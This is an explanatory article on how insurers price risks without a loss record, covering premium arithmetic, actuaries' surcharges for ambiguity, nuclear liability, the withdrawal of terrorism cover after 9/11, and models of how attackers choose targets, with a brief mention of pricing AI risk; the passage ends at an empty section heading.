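# Insuring risks without a loss history: terrorism after 9/11, early cyber cover and catastrophic AI harm

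## How insurers price a risk, and what they lack without a loss record

In an insurance contract, a policyholder pays a fixed sum, the premium, and an insurer promises to pay for specified losses over a set term, usually a year. Insurers can do this cheaply when they hold many similar policies and have a loss record, meaning past claims that show how often losses occur and how large they are. The loss record for car accidents and deaths covers millions of cases. For terrorism, attacks on computer systems and catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI), insurers have had a short record or none, but have still had to decide whether to sell cover, how much and at what price.

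### The parts of a premium

A price starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over the possible losses. A 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $100,000. An insurer that charged exactly this would have nothing left for staff, brokers and claims handling, and an ordinary run of bad luck would ruin it. Insurers therefore add a loading for expenses and two safety loadings (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015, *Insurability of Cyber Risk*). One safety loading covers process risk, the chance swings of claims around a known average, and the other covers parameter risk, the possibility that the insurer has the average wrong.

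Safety costs money because it takes capital, the funds from which an insurer pays claims in a year when premiums fall short. The investors who supply it could put it elsewhere and want a return for exposing it. In its simplest form the price is therefore:

premium = (expected loss + yearly cost of capital × capital held) ÷ (1 − share of premium spent on expenses)

Insurers also restrict what they cover through the terms of the policy. A limit caps what the policy pays. A retention, or deductible, leaves the first part of a loss with the policyholder, and an exclusion removes a named cause of loss. Insurers pass on part of the risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The market's capacity for a given risk is the total loss that insurers and reinsurers can absorb with their capital.

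Insurers usually judge whether a price was right by the loss ratio, which is claims paid as a percentage of premiums earned. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the normal target as 40% to 60% and treats a ratio above 90% as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims.

### One expected loss, two prices

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, so its expected yearly loss is $100 million. If the losses are independent, like house fires in different towns, the number of losses each year stays fairly close to ten. The standard deviation of the yearly total, the usual measure of spread around an average, is $10 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $31 million. To survive a year three standard deviations worse than the average, the insurer needs about $94 million beyond the expected loss. If that capital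 costs 10% a year, it adds $9.4 million, and the total premium before expenses is about $109 million, or 1.09 times the expected loss.

If a single event instead hits either all 1,000 policies or none, each policyholder still faces a 1% chance of loss, and the expected loss is still $100 million. But on average the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. To cover that year, it must hold $9.9 billion beyond the expected loss, which costs $990 million every year. Premiums therefore total $1.09 billion, about eleven times the expected loss. Everyone in this example knows the probability exactly, so the whole mark-up is the cost of holding capital.

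The common-event book also gives the insurer little to learn from. Its loss ratio is zero in almost every year and about 900% in the year of the event. There is a nine in ten chance that a decade passes without a claim, which would leave customers wondering what they had paid for. Reinsurance helps because a reinsurer can hold the same capital against several unrelated catastrophes, but only if the world has enough unrelated business to set against the event.

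If nobody knows the probability and experts put it anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, the same method gives a premium for the independent book of $13 million at the low end and $521 million at the high end. An insurer that treats every value in that range as equally likely has an expected loss of $255 million and a standard deviation of about $150 million, three times what it would be if the insurer knew the rate to be 2.55%. Selling more policies does not remove the error from not knowing the rate, because the same unknown rate applies to every policy. With ten times as many policies, chance variation would fall from 20% of the expected loss to 6%, but the error from not knowing the rate would stay at 55%.

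For the common-event book, by contrast, the premium moves only from $1.01 billion to $1.45 billion if the insurer insists on being able to pay the full $10 billion, because most of the premium covers the cost of capital. Insurers commonly use a looser standard, the probable maximum loss, which is the loss they expect to be exceeded only once in a stated period such as 250 years. With a 250-year period, the insurer holds no capital for an event with a yearly probability of 0.1%, and a premium of $10 million is enough. At 0.5% it must hold capital for the event, and the premium is about $1.05 billion. The premium therefore differs about a hundredfold between two estimates less than half a percentage point apart, and no plausible loss record could show which is right.

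### Which risks insurers can cover

Baruch Berliner's 1982 checklist of insurability, which economists still use, has nine criteria. The five actuarial criteria are that losses should be independent and predictable, the largest possible loss should not threaten the insurer's solvency, the average loss should be moderate, losses should be frequent enough to pool, and neither insurer nor buyer should know far more than the other. The two market criteria are that the premium must be adequate for the insurer and affordable for the buyer, and that buyers must find the limits acceptable. The last two are that the cover must be consistent with public policy and legal.

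The criterion about knowledge covers two problems. Adverse selection arises when the buyers who know they are bad risks are the most eager to buy. Moral hazard arises when policyholders have less incentive to prevent a loss because someone else will pay for it, and it grows with the amount of cover. Insurers counter moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, pricing each customer's risk individually, inspecting, making cover conditional on precautions, and refusing claims from those who broke the conditions. Most of these tools require the insurer to know which precautions work, which it would ordinarily learn from a loss record.

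Large-scale terrorism scores poorly on this list. Attackers choose when and where to strike, one attack can lead to claims on thousands of policies, serious attacks are rare, and the insured losses of September 2001 came to $32.5 billion by Trout's account. Terrorism also tends to fail the market criteria because, as in the worked example, a premium that repays the capital may be many times the expected loss, and many owners will not pay it.

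Cyber risk is a more mixed case. Biener and colleagues searched a database of 22,075 publicly reported operational losses from 1971 to 2009 and found 994 that counted as cyber incidents. In 16.8% of these, the loss was connected with a loss at another firm. They concluded that linked losses, scarce data and unequal information were serious obstacles to insuring cyber risk. They did not consider the size of losses a serious obstacle, because the median was $1.9 million and insurers capped what they would pay. That last judgment is now dated, since the data stop in 2009 and the largest "cyber" loss among them, $13 billion, was money laundering through a branch of the Bank of China. The sample gives little basis for judging a single failure that stops thousands of companies at once, as later cyber scenarios describe. Biener and colleagues also warn that technical change can make old losses a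 poor guide to new ones.

### What insurers charge for not knowing

*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports three postal surveys on how much more insurers charge when the probability of a loss is in doubt. People who set insurance prices for a living priced hypothetical risks in "known" and "ambiguous" versions. The best estimate of the probability was the same in both, but experts all agreed on it in the known versions and disagreed widely about it in the ambiguous ones.

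Actuaries were surveyed first, and 463 of 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society sent usable answers. In one scenario, a manufacturer wanted to price a warranty covering 100,000 machines for a computer part that cost $100 to repair. At a 1% failure rate, the expected loss is $1 a machine. When failures were independent, the median actuary asked the equivalent of $1.05 a machine if the failure rate was known and $2.00 if it was ambiguous. When either all the machines failed or none did, the prices were $1.22 and $11.11. The $11.11 price would be fair only if the true probability of failure were about 11%.

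Part of this surcharge is sound when failures are independent, because an unknown rate widens the spread of total claims, as in the worked example, so $2.00 may be reasonable. The surcharge is hard to defend when all the machines fail together, because there is then only one gamble and only the average probability should count. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992), which first reported the actuaries' answers, notes that these prices conflict with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. Each figure comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, so the exact multiples deserve little trust. However, the surcharge for machines failing together was also about tenfold at a probability of 0.1% and only twofold at 10%, so it was heaviest for rare events.

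Underwriters, who decide whether to accept a risk and on what terms, showed a weaker form of the same pattern. The researchers wrote to 190 insurance companies and received 171 questionnaires from 43 of them. They asked respondents to price a $1 million loss with a 1% probability, an expected loss of $10,000, and to leave out expenses and profit. The table converts the average answers into premiums.

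| Risk | Probability and loss known | Probability ambiguous | Size of loss uncertain | Both in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed peril | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leak from an underground chemical tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Even when the risk was fully known, the underwriters wanted premiums well above the expected loss. Kunreuther and colleagues suspect that they were considering their existing portfolios and solvency. That would fit the "safety-first" rule, under which a firm sets a maximum acceptable probability of insolvency and prices each new risk to stay below it.

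Reinsurers were the least likely to reply, with 123 of 1,390 responding. They too charged more for uncertainty, about twice as much for a defective batch of products when both the probability and the loss were unclear. In later interviews, reinsurers said they would probably write the policy at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was merely unfamiliar, but they tended to decline at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact. The questionnaires had not captured this distinction. Six of the actuaries had also refused to insure, and all six had received ambiguous versions.

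None of the respondents had money at stake, and response rates among underwriters and reinsurers were low, so the sample may be unrepresentative. Still, three professions erred in the same direction, and their surcharges can accumulate. According to their notes, one actuary multiplied the expected loss by 100/70, and another multiplied it by 1.25 and called this a confidence factor. An underwriter who receives such a figure without the notes may add a second margin for the same uncertainty, then pay for a third in the price of reinsurance.

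### Substitutes for a record

Insurers without a loss record generally combine analogy, judgment, inspection and scenarios. Analogy means borrowing the numbers of a related risk, which can mislead. In Biener and colleagues' sample, the average cyber loss was $41 million, against $100 million for other operational losses, which also had a much heavier tail of extreme cases. A cyber price copied from the wider class would have been more than twice as high as it should have been.

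Without a loss record for a whole class of risks, an insurer can inspect the thing it insures and price the risk from its condition. An insurer of underground tanks, for example, can require an audit of each tank and base the premium on features such as the materials the tank stores. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI. It argues that AI systems change too quickly for claims data ever to catch up, and proposes using scores on performance tests instead, though only claims can show whether those scores predict losses.

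Nuclear power is a rare case where this kind of pricing can be checked against events. By Trout's account, the premiums that American insurers charged around 1981 implied one serious accident (damage to a reactor core) in about 400 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. He takes the figure from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated a rate of 1 in 20,000, fifty times lower. Trout adds that a 1992 review of actual accident data found a rate closer to the one implied by the premiums.

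*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) shows how to infer the accident probability implied by an insurer's price. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, noted that nuclear insurers charged $32,500 for the first million dollars of liability cover on a typical reactor, and less for each further layer until the price levelled off at $1,000 per million above $40 million. About 58% of premiums were available for claims. The implied probability of a loss above $40 million is therefore $1,000 × 0.58 ÷ $1 million = 0.00058, or about one such accident in 1,700 reactor-years.

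The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979 led to $25 million in settled claims. Insurers' premiums had implied one accident of that size every 1,060 reactor-years, while the government's Reactor Safety Study had implied one every 33,000. The accident came after roughly 500. Wood calculates that if the government's figure had been right, the chance of an accident that early would have been 1.5%. He accepts that a single event cannot confirm any estimate, but thinks this one rules out the government's. The study had traced every chain of failures its team could think of, and any chain they missed made reactors look safer than they were. Insurers' scenarios for terrorism and cyber losses have the same weakness.

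The insurers' prices do not establish that they foresaw the true accident rate, because the calculation assumes that they earned no excess profit and charged nothing for bearing risk. The price stayed flat above $40 million although larger accidents are rarer, and the manager of the nuclear pools said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. Above $40 million, then, the premium was largely payment for tying up capital, and insurers probably thought accidents less likely than their prices implied. In the layer that Three Mile Island reached, the price was still above this minimum, so it is firmer evidence of the accident rate insurers expected. They were probably right partly because they were cautious, and that caution was useful.

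Insurers have also refined the price since. American Nuclear Insurers, the joint body that writes this cover, inspects each plant and can add a surcharge based on what it finds. Trout reports that the resulting ratings agree with the regulator's reports. But insurers have always limited how much cover they will sell. In 1973 none would sell more than $95 million of liability cover on a reactor at any premium, and after inflation the maximum has hardly grown since 1957. Federal law dealt with damage above the limit.

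All of these methods require insurers to know they are carrying the risk. Nuclear insurers knew from the first plant, but commercial property insurers in the United States were unaware that they were carrying terrorism risk. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* notes that before September 2001 they neither charged for terrorism nor excluded it from standard commercial policies, even though a truck bomb had exploded beneath the World Trade Center in 1993.

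## The withdrawal of terrorism cover after 11 September 2001

American insurers had included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies because they had seen little of it at home, according to *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress. Hartwig's *September 11, 2001* (2002), a review by the chief economist of the industry's Insurance Information Institute, reports that insurers had paid $510 million for the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and $125 million for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The two bombings cost an average of about $80 million a year over 1993 to 2000, in an industry with more than $300 billion of surplus (assets minus liabilities).

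Given that record, a separate charge for terrorism cover would have added little to most premiums. Competition was also pushing prices down, and American businesses' spending on risk fell by 42% relative to their revenue between 1992 and 2000. Even the policies on the World Trade Center had no terrorism exclusion in 2001. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owns large insurers, later called the free cover "foolish".

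### The loss and who paid it

The Insurance Information Institute's *Terrorism Risk* puts the insured loss of 11 September at about $32.5 billion, or $40.02 billion in 2010 dollars. That is roughly 400 years of terrorism losses at the earlier average. The breakdown by line of insurance comes from the institute's higher estimate of August 2002, $40.2 billion. EHS Today's *9/11 and Insurance* (2002) listed the main items.

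| Line of insurance | Estimated loss, 2002 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business interruption | $11 billion | 27% |
| Liability, other than aviation | $10 billion | 25% |
| Property, other than the twin towers | $6 billion | 15% |
| The twin towers | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| Aviation liability | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| Life | $2.7 billion | 7% |
| Workers' compensation | $2 billion | 5% |
| Other | $1.5 billion | 4% |

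The shares are approximate, especially for liability, which consultants estimated at anywhere from $5 billion to $20 billion, but they show that one event caused losses across many kinds of insurance. Life insurance and workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work and the families of those killed, had never had a catastrophe before. An insurer that thought it had diversified by selling several kinds of policy could receive claims on all of them.

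Insurers soon decided not to invoke their war exclusions and paid the claims. In later GAO testimony, *Terrorism Insurance*, Hillman (2002) estimated that reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the cost. Hartwig's figures give the same share, with $27 billion of reinsurance, but he includes reinsurance that ordinary insurers sold one another. By July 2002 only one reinsurer had failed, Taisei of Japan, which had taken on too much aviation risk.

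### Seven days' notice for the airlines

Airlines lost their terrorism cover first, because their contracts let insurers cancel it on seven days' notice if they judged that the risk had risen substantially. Airlines bought this cover as part of liability insurance for acts of war, which they added to their main policies for about 2 cents a passenger, according to FlightGlobal. On 17 September most of the major insurers gave notice together, effective 24 September.

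In its place they offered $50 million of cover for damage to people and property on the ground, at $1.25 a passenger. Wastnage reported in *Flight International* that month that airports and aircraft lessors normally required around $750 million. FlightGlobal gives $1 billion as the minimum for lessors and banks. Airlines without the required cover would have breached their contracts each time they took off, so a general grounding looked likely.

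Most governments then agreed to insure the liability above $50 million, typically for $7.50 a departure. On a flight with 100 passengers, that was 7.5 cents per passenger, compared with $1.25 per passenger for the first $50 million, even though the governments' part of the cover was much larger. The price had little to do with the risk that governments were taking on. A US law of 21 September also required the government to pay terrorism losses above $100 million for 180 days and to reimburse airlines for increases in their premiums.

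Governments meant these indemnities to last weeks but kept renewing them. According to FAA's *Third Party War Risk Liability Insurance* (2002), a notice from the US aviation regulator, the transportation secretary extended the American scheme in August 2002 for another 60 days, to 16 October. The Ex-Im Bank, a US government lender that finances aircraft exports, told airlines it would not enforce its insurance requirement and repeated that assurance until at least the end of September 2002.

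Airlines objected to the $1.25 charge. Christopher Duncan, Delta's chief risk officer, calculated that even if airlines had to pay for all the damage on the ground, the cost would be about 35 cents a passenger. Insurers replied that the charge also paid for future risks. Commercial cover at the old limits returned, but at a high price. The American insurer AIG offered $1 billion of cover at an estimated $3.10 a passenger, later $2.25. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Airline insurance available* reports that a group led by AIG sold British Airways, KLM and Virgin Atlantic $1 billion of cover for any one event and $2 billion in total.

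### The January renewals

Reinsurers generally had to wait for their contracts, called treaties, to expire before excluding terrorism. Hartwig says that about 70% expired on 31 December 2001. GAO could not verify that share but found general agreement that most treaties ended then. Regulators do not review reinsurance terms, since both sides are professionals, so reinsurers did not need their approval to exclude terrorism. Nearly all reinsurers excluded it, with exceptions mostly for businesses that no one expected terrorists to attack.

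Primary insurers, which sell policies to the public, could then spend up to a year bearing alone a risk that reinsurers had mostly carried before. Their policies come up for renewal evenly through the year, and state regulators told GAO that losing reinsurance was generally not a good enough reason to cancel or change one early. Insurers also had to give 30 to 60 days' notice of a major change. New wording needed state approval, though many states exempted policies for large customers.

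### The standard exclusion

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard insurance policy wording, filed a terrorism exclusion in every state in mid-November 2001. According to *The ISO Terrorism Exclusions*, from the insurance reference publisher IRMI, the first version excluded all terrorism and defined it so broadly that a political opponent throwing a brick through the window of a party's headquarters would have counted. The definition also included interference with electronic or information systems for a political or ideological end.

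After regulators objected, ISO limited the exclusion to large attacks. In property policies, it applied only if an attack caused more than $25 million of insured damage, counted across all insurers in the United States and Canada. Attacks within 72 hours that seemed to have a common purpose or leadership counted as one. In liability policies, damage anywhere in the world counted towards the $25 million, and the death or serious injury of 50 people also triggered the exclusion. The exclusion applied to nuclear, biological and chemical attacks of any size.

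Once the damage from an attack passed the threshold, insurers owed nothing, not even for the first $25 million. Every policyholder would have had full cover after an attack that did $24 million of damage, but after one that did $26 million, a shopkeeper with $50,000 of damage would have collected nothing.

Officials of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state regulators, told GAO that $25 million was the most a single company could absorb. A loss of that size would have threatened the solvency of 886 insurers, about 44% of those selling commercial policies. However, the threshold applied to the whole market's loss, and many insurers would have shared the loss from a city-centre attack. The exclusion therefore also applied to attacks that insurers could have afforded to cover.

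The NAIC recommended approval on 21 December, and by 22 February 2002, 45 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico had agreed, mainly to keep insurers solvent. Hartwig adds that insurers unable to exclude terrorism might have stopped selling in risky places, leaving customers there without cover for ordinary fires and storms. California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, which made up more than 35% of the commercial market, refused. New York and California considered the threshold too low. The refusals probably protected smaller firms more than owners of landmark buildings, because all five states let large buyers negotiate terms outside the regulations. Several states made their approval temporary, and the Alaska Division of Insurance (2002) withdrew its approval after Congress passed a federal backstop that November.

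Two kinds of cover remained despite the exclusion. In nearly all states, workers' compensation must pay whatever the cause of an injury. In about 30 states, the law also required property insurers to pay for fire damage whatever started the fire, though not for income lost as a result. The fire requirement mattered because fire had caused a substantial part of the damage at the World Trade Center.

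Regulators would not let workers' compensation insurers charge more for the risk either. According to IRMI's *The Impact of TRIA on Workers Compensation Insurance*, the industry's rating body proposed adding 4% to all rates for catastrophes, and the states refused. Insurers could still choose their customers, and Hartwig reports that many were cutting back on employers with more than 50 workers at one site. Some of those employers had to turn to the state plans that insure firms no one else will take.

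### O'Hare and other quotations

The best-known price of the period comes from Chicago's chief financial officer, who told a Senate committee on 25 October 2001 that the city had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of war and terrorism liability cover (Knorr 2001, *Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr*). The insurer cancelled the policy and quoted $6.95 million for $150 million of cover, about 278 times as much per dollar insured. Later accounts often attach these figures to O'Hare alone, but they also included Chicago's second airport, Midway. Ignoring the insurer's costs, the old price would have broken even with a full loss once in 6,000 years, and the new one with a full loss about once in 22 years.

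An insurance academic quoted in vLex's *Post September Premiums Soar* called O'Hare the most extreme case he had seen, so it should not be treated as typical of the market. The table compares it with an offer that Williams (2001) reported from another airport in the same week, and with others reported by Hillman, the San Diego Tribune (2002) and the Los Angeles Times (2002). The airport rows are for liability cover and the rest are for property cover.

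| Buyer | Terrorism cover | Yearly premium | Premium per $100 of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago airports, before the attacks | $750 million | $125,000 | $0.02 |
| Chicago airports, October 2001 | $150 million | $6.95 million | $4.63 |
| Another airport, October 2001 | $100 million | $572,950 | $0.57 |
| Midwestern shopping mall, early 2002 | $100 million | $750,000 | $0.75 |
| East Coast developer, early 2002 | $75 million | $1.125 million | $1.50 |
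| Buyer of a major property, early 2002 | $300 million | $6 million | $2.00 |
| Golden Gate Bridge, by July 2002 | $90 million | $550,000 | $0.61 |
| Example of an office building, November 2002 | $20 million | nearly $1.5 million | about $7.50 |

Part of this spread reflects differences between targets, and part reflects conditions attached to the offers. The bridge's managers declined an offer that required them to buy a costly property policy from the same insurer. Even so, the bridge, an obvious target, was offered cover at a twelfth of the rate quoted for an ordinary-sounding office building.

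Insurers offered larger amounts of terrorism cover as 2002 went on. Early in the year an insurer would offer at most $150 million, perhaps a tenth of a large building's ordinary cover, and often with double the usual deductible. By July several offered as much as $500 million, though $100 million to $200 million was more common. In a survey that month by Prudential Securities, fewer than half of commercial customers had any terrorism cover. Some could not get it at any price, while others thought it too expensive, thought an attack too unlikely, or expected the government to help.

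### Depleted capital or a lost probability

After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, insurers kept selling coastal windstorm cover, at much higher prices and with special deductibles. After September 2001, however, most of them stopped selling terrorism cover. Economists and insurers have offered two main explanations.

One is depleted capital. A huge loss uses up the funds behind every policy, raising new funds quickly is expensive, and insurers sell less until they have rebuilt. Verisk's *First-Ever Nine-Month Net Loss for Property/Casualty Industry* (2001) reports that the surplus of American property and casualty insurers fell by 11.2% in the first nine months of 2001, to $281.9 billion, but more than half of that fall came before July. The surplus behind the commercial lines that terrorists were most likely to hit was much smaller, and Hartwig estimates that it dropped from $100 billion to perhaps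 $80 billion.

The depletion of insurers' capital explains the general rise in insurance prices, which had begun before the attacks, and some of the airline surcharge, which insurers partly justified as a way to recover their losses. It does not explain why they withdrew terrorism cover but kept selling other commercial cover at higher prices. Insurers also raised new capital quickly, reaching $20.5 billion by the end of 2001, about half the expected loss, and $28 billion by mid-July 2002. Most of it went into other lines that were short of capacity. If depletion had been the main obstacle, at least some of the new money should have gone into terrorism cover, where prices had risen most.

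The other explanation is that insurers no longer trusted any estimate of how likely an attack was. Thomas Thomsen, head of aviation at the reinsurer Munich Re, told FlightGlobal that if the size of a claim was unpredictable, "we cannot calculate a premium and we will not cover it". Reinsurers had given Kunreuther and colleagues a similar reason for declining a risk at any price. This explanation also accounts for why insurers excluded only terrorism.

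Such statements deserve some skepticism, because insurers were telling Congress that terrorism was uninsurable while asking it to reinsure the risk. An insurer that expected a federal backstop had good reason to wait for it before selling cover. The speed of withdrawal does not help distinguish between the explanations, because contract terms mostly determined the timing: a week for airlines, the next renewal for reinsurers, and up to a year for everyone else.

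Another difficulty with the second explanation is that insurers had no better data on 10 September than a week later. They had assumed that the probability was close to zero, and the attacks discredited that assumption without giving them a better estimate. The two explanations are connected, because under the 250-year standard a small rise in the suspected probability can require an insurer to hold capital for the whole loss. Buffett wrote in November 2001 that a nuclear attack could have cost insurers $1 trillion, more than the net worth of all the world's property and casualty insurers, and this had been just as true a year earlier, when insurers were not worried about it.

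The partial return of cover in 2002 fits this combination. CFO magazine named only three sellers of separate terrorism policies at first, Lloyd's of London, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway. They could not estimate the odds of an attack any better than other insurers, but they capped their possible losses and had enough capital to cover them. A typical policy paid up to a fixed total once and was not renewed after a loss, and AIG's had to name each building it covered. Buyers who wanted more cover than one seller would provide had trouble combining policies because each insurer had written its own wording.

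## Pricing attacks by people who choose their targets

For the insurers that resumed selling terrorism cover in 2002, a longer loss record would have been less useful than it is for storms, because attackers respond to defences. "Storms will not change course after you build a seawall," said John Major, an actuary at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (Insurance Journal, 2002). Gordon Woo, a mathematician at Risk Management Solutions, which sells catastrophe models to insurers, observed in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002) that an earthquake finds the weakest part of a building but does not seek out the weakest building in a region, as a terrorist may.

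Past attacks show which targets were attractive and poorly guarded at the time. Owners and police usually improve security at those places afterwards, so the record goes out of date partly because of the attacks it lists.

### Two targets and one attacker

Suppose a group can carry out one attack and picks the target with the highest expected damage, meaning the target's value multiplied by the chance of success. Target A is worth 100 and target B is worth 80, and an attack on either has a 50% chance of succeeding. Expected damage is 50 at A and 40 at B, so the group attacks A. A's owner then installs barriers that cut the chance of success there to 30%. An attack on A would now have an expected damage of only 30, so the group attacks B instead. A's expected damage has fallen from 50 to zero, but the total has fallen only from 50 to 40.

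| Defences | Target the group picks | Total expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 50 |
| A's chance cut to 40% | Either | 40 |
| A's chance cut to 30% | B | 40 |
| A's chance cut to 30%, but the group cannot see it | A | 30 |
| A's chance cut to 30% and B's to 35% | A | 30 |

Only the first cut, from 50% to 40%, reduces total damage. The second, to 30%, just moves the attack to B. If B's owner adds barriers too, the group returns to A, whose owner may then spend more.

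Insurers normally discount the premium for a protected property by the expected loss that the protection removes. An insurer that covers only A could give a discount of the full 50. An insurer that covers both saves only 10, because A's barriers shift a risk of 40 to B. If it gives A a discount of 50, it must charge B 40 more, although B's owner has changed nothing. If B has a separate insurer, that insurer may never hear about A's barriers and may continue to charge nothing for a risk of 40. Sprinklers do not raise this problem, because protecting one building from fire does not make a fire in another more likely.

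### From the example to a formula

In the example the group always attacks the best target, so the authorities could put their guards there. Attackers who expect this will choose their targets unpredictably. Major (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, proposed modelling the problem with game theory and search theory, which military planners had used in wartime. He thought that even a highly simplified model could be useful to insurers if they had access to terrorism experts.

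Woo derived a formula for the probability of attack on each target. His attackers choose targets at random, but with odds that leave the authorities nothing to gain by moving guards from one place to another. That requires an extra unit of defence to prevent the same expected harm everywhere, so:

probability of attack is proportional to 1 ÷ (value of the target to the attacker × reduction in the chance of success from one more unit of defence)

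He then assumed that valuable targets are already heavily protected, so one more guard achieves less there. If the effect of the extra guard is proportional to value to the power −λ, the probability of attack is proportional to value to the power (λ − 1). With λ at 1.5, a figure chosen here for illustration, a target four times as valuable as another is only twice as likely to be attacked. Defences therefore shift some of the risk from the most valuable targets to less valuable ones.

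Nobody can measure a building's value to a terrorist, so Woo had experts in mind who would rank cities and types of target in tiers. To turn ranks into numbers he borrowed Fechner's law, a rule from psychology under which equal steps in perception correspond to equal ratios in the thing perceived. The result is:

log(probability of attack) = a − b₁ × city tier − b₂ × target-type tier

Each step down the ranking of cities divides the probability by the same factor. If that factor were two, a bridge in a fourth-tier city would face one-eighth of the risk of a similar bridge in a first-tier city. Woo compared the formula to the Gutenberg-Richter law, which relates the frequency of earthquakes to their size. Seismologists fit that law to very large numbers of recorded earthquakes, but the two slopes in Woo's formula depend on a small number of attacks and on expert judgment.

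The formula distributes attacks among targets but does not give how many attacks to expect. Woo sketched a second model to estimate the frequency of attacks causing more than $1 billion of loss or 500 deaths. In this model, security is either relaxed or strict, and large attacks succeed only while it is relaxed. Each success makes security strict, and it then gradually lapses. If attacks succeed at a rate of U a year under relaxed security, and strict security lapses at a rate of V a year, the long-run frequency is UV ÷ (U + V). For example, if attackers need five years on average to succeed and strict security lasts ten, a large attack occurs about every 15 years. If governments keep security strict for 20 years, the interval becomes 25 years.

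By this reasoning, the months after a major attack are among the safest, yet in 2001 insurers charged most in those months. This does not prove the market wrong, because Woo offered the model as an illustration, with no estimates of U or V, and insurers were also charging for scarce capital and for their doubts about any estimate.

Some evidence suggests that terrorists choose targets in this way. Berrebi and Lakdawalla (2007), in *How Does Terrorism Risk Vary Across Space and Time?*, mapped attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004 and found that terrorists favoured places close to their own bases, international borders and centres of government. RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) points to the four London bombers of 2005, who attacked public transport, which had minimal security, rather than a well-defended government building. The Israeli data are much stronger evidence, because RMS picked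 its example after the attack to support the principle behind its own product. Neither source shows that protecting one place moved an attack to another. Shan and Zhuang (2013) caution that most models assume that terrorists are strategic, and built one that also allows for attackers who do not respond to defences.

### One owner's protection, another's risk

If protection moves attacks to other people, owners will tend to buy too much of it. Lakdawalla and Zanjani used this to explain why governments support terrorism insurance more than other catastrophe cover in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (2002, published 2005). An owner deciding whether to hire guards or leave a city centre compares the cost with the fall in his own risk, but ignores the extra risk to others and the damage to national morale if leaving looks like surrender.

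The direct remedy would be to tax guards, barriers and relocation, but a government can rarely tell whether a firm avoided a downtown tower because of terrorism or for ordinary business reasons. Subsidising insurance discourages these precautions indirectly, because well-insured owners have less reason to protect themselves. Insurers normally try to limit this effect, known as moral hazard, but here the subsidy is meant to produce it.

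If the government subsidizes insurance with a fixed sum for each dollar of cover, an owner who installs barriers still keeps the whole saving in premium. If it pays a share of the premium instead, it also takes a share of the saving, which further weakens the owner's incentive to install them. In Lakdawalla and Zanjani's model, a small enough subsidy always does some good when protection harms others, because it barely distorts the insurance market, but larger subsidies distort it more.

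The case for subsidizing insurance can reverse when attackers cannot see the protection. Hidden protection makes terrorism less rewarding in general without steering attackers to a neighbour. A group that also uses peaceful methods, such as propaganda, may turn to those, which makes everyone safer. Owners then buy too little protection, and the better policy may be to tax insurance. Lakdawalla and Zanjani's example of private protection that helped other owners is Lojack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. A radical group that puts everything into violence would not change its behaviour. At the opposite extreme, where a group concentrates on the single weakest target, every owner wants to be slightly better protected than the next, and the spending race has no stable end unless insurance is free and complete.

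The argument fits the scale of government support. Lakdawalla and Zanjani put the American commitment to terrorism insurance at more than $250 billion over three years, while the federal flood insurance fund could borrow at most $1.5 billion from the Treasury. This is weak evidence of motive, though, since governments could have acted simply because insurers had stopped selling. The argument also depends on insured owners spending less on security, but the studies Lakdawalla and Zanjani cite for this cover car theft, workers' compensation and health insurance, not terrorism.

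One party's protection can also directly reduce the risk to others. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed such cases in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using the example of airlines that pass baggage to one another. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag that another airline failed to screen.

Suppose two airlines would each lose $100 million if one of their aircraft were destroyed. An airline that does not screen bags has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own aircraft, and a 20% chance of transferring one that destroys the other airline's. These odds are far too high, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Screening saves an airline $20 million in expected loss if the other airline also screens. If the other does not, it saves only $16 million, because a transferred bag would sometimes have destroyed the aircraft anyway. If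 screening costs $18 million, each airline will screen only if the other does. Each pays $18 million if both screen and expects to lose $36 million if neither does. They could still end up with neither screening, because neither would gain by screening alone. If screening cost $22 million, neither would screen even if the other did, and they would still be worse off than if both were required to.

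An insurer's discount for screening an airline's own bags would therefore be too small, whereas A's discount in the earlier example was too large. An insurer covering both airlines could profitably offer a discount on condition that both screen. An insurer covering only one would not benefit from the safety of the other's aircraft. For a related reason, Lakdawalla and Talley recommend a mutual public insurance pool for potential targets. They concluded that ordinary liability law could not give owners the right incentives.

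### What the commercial models contain

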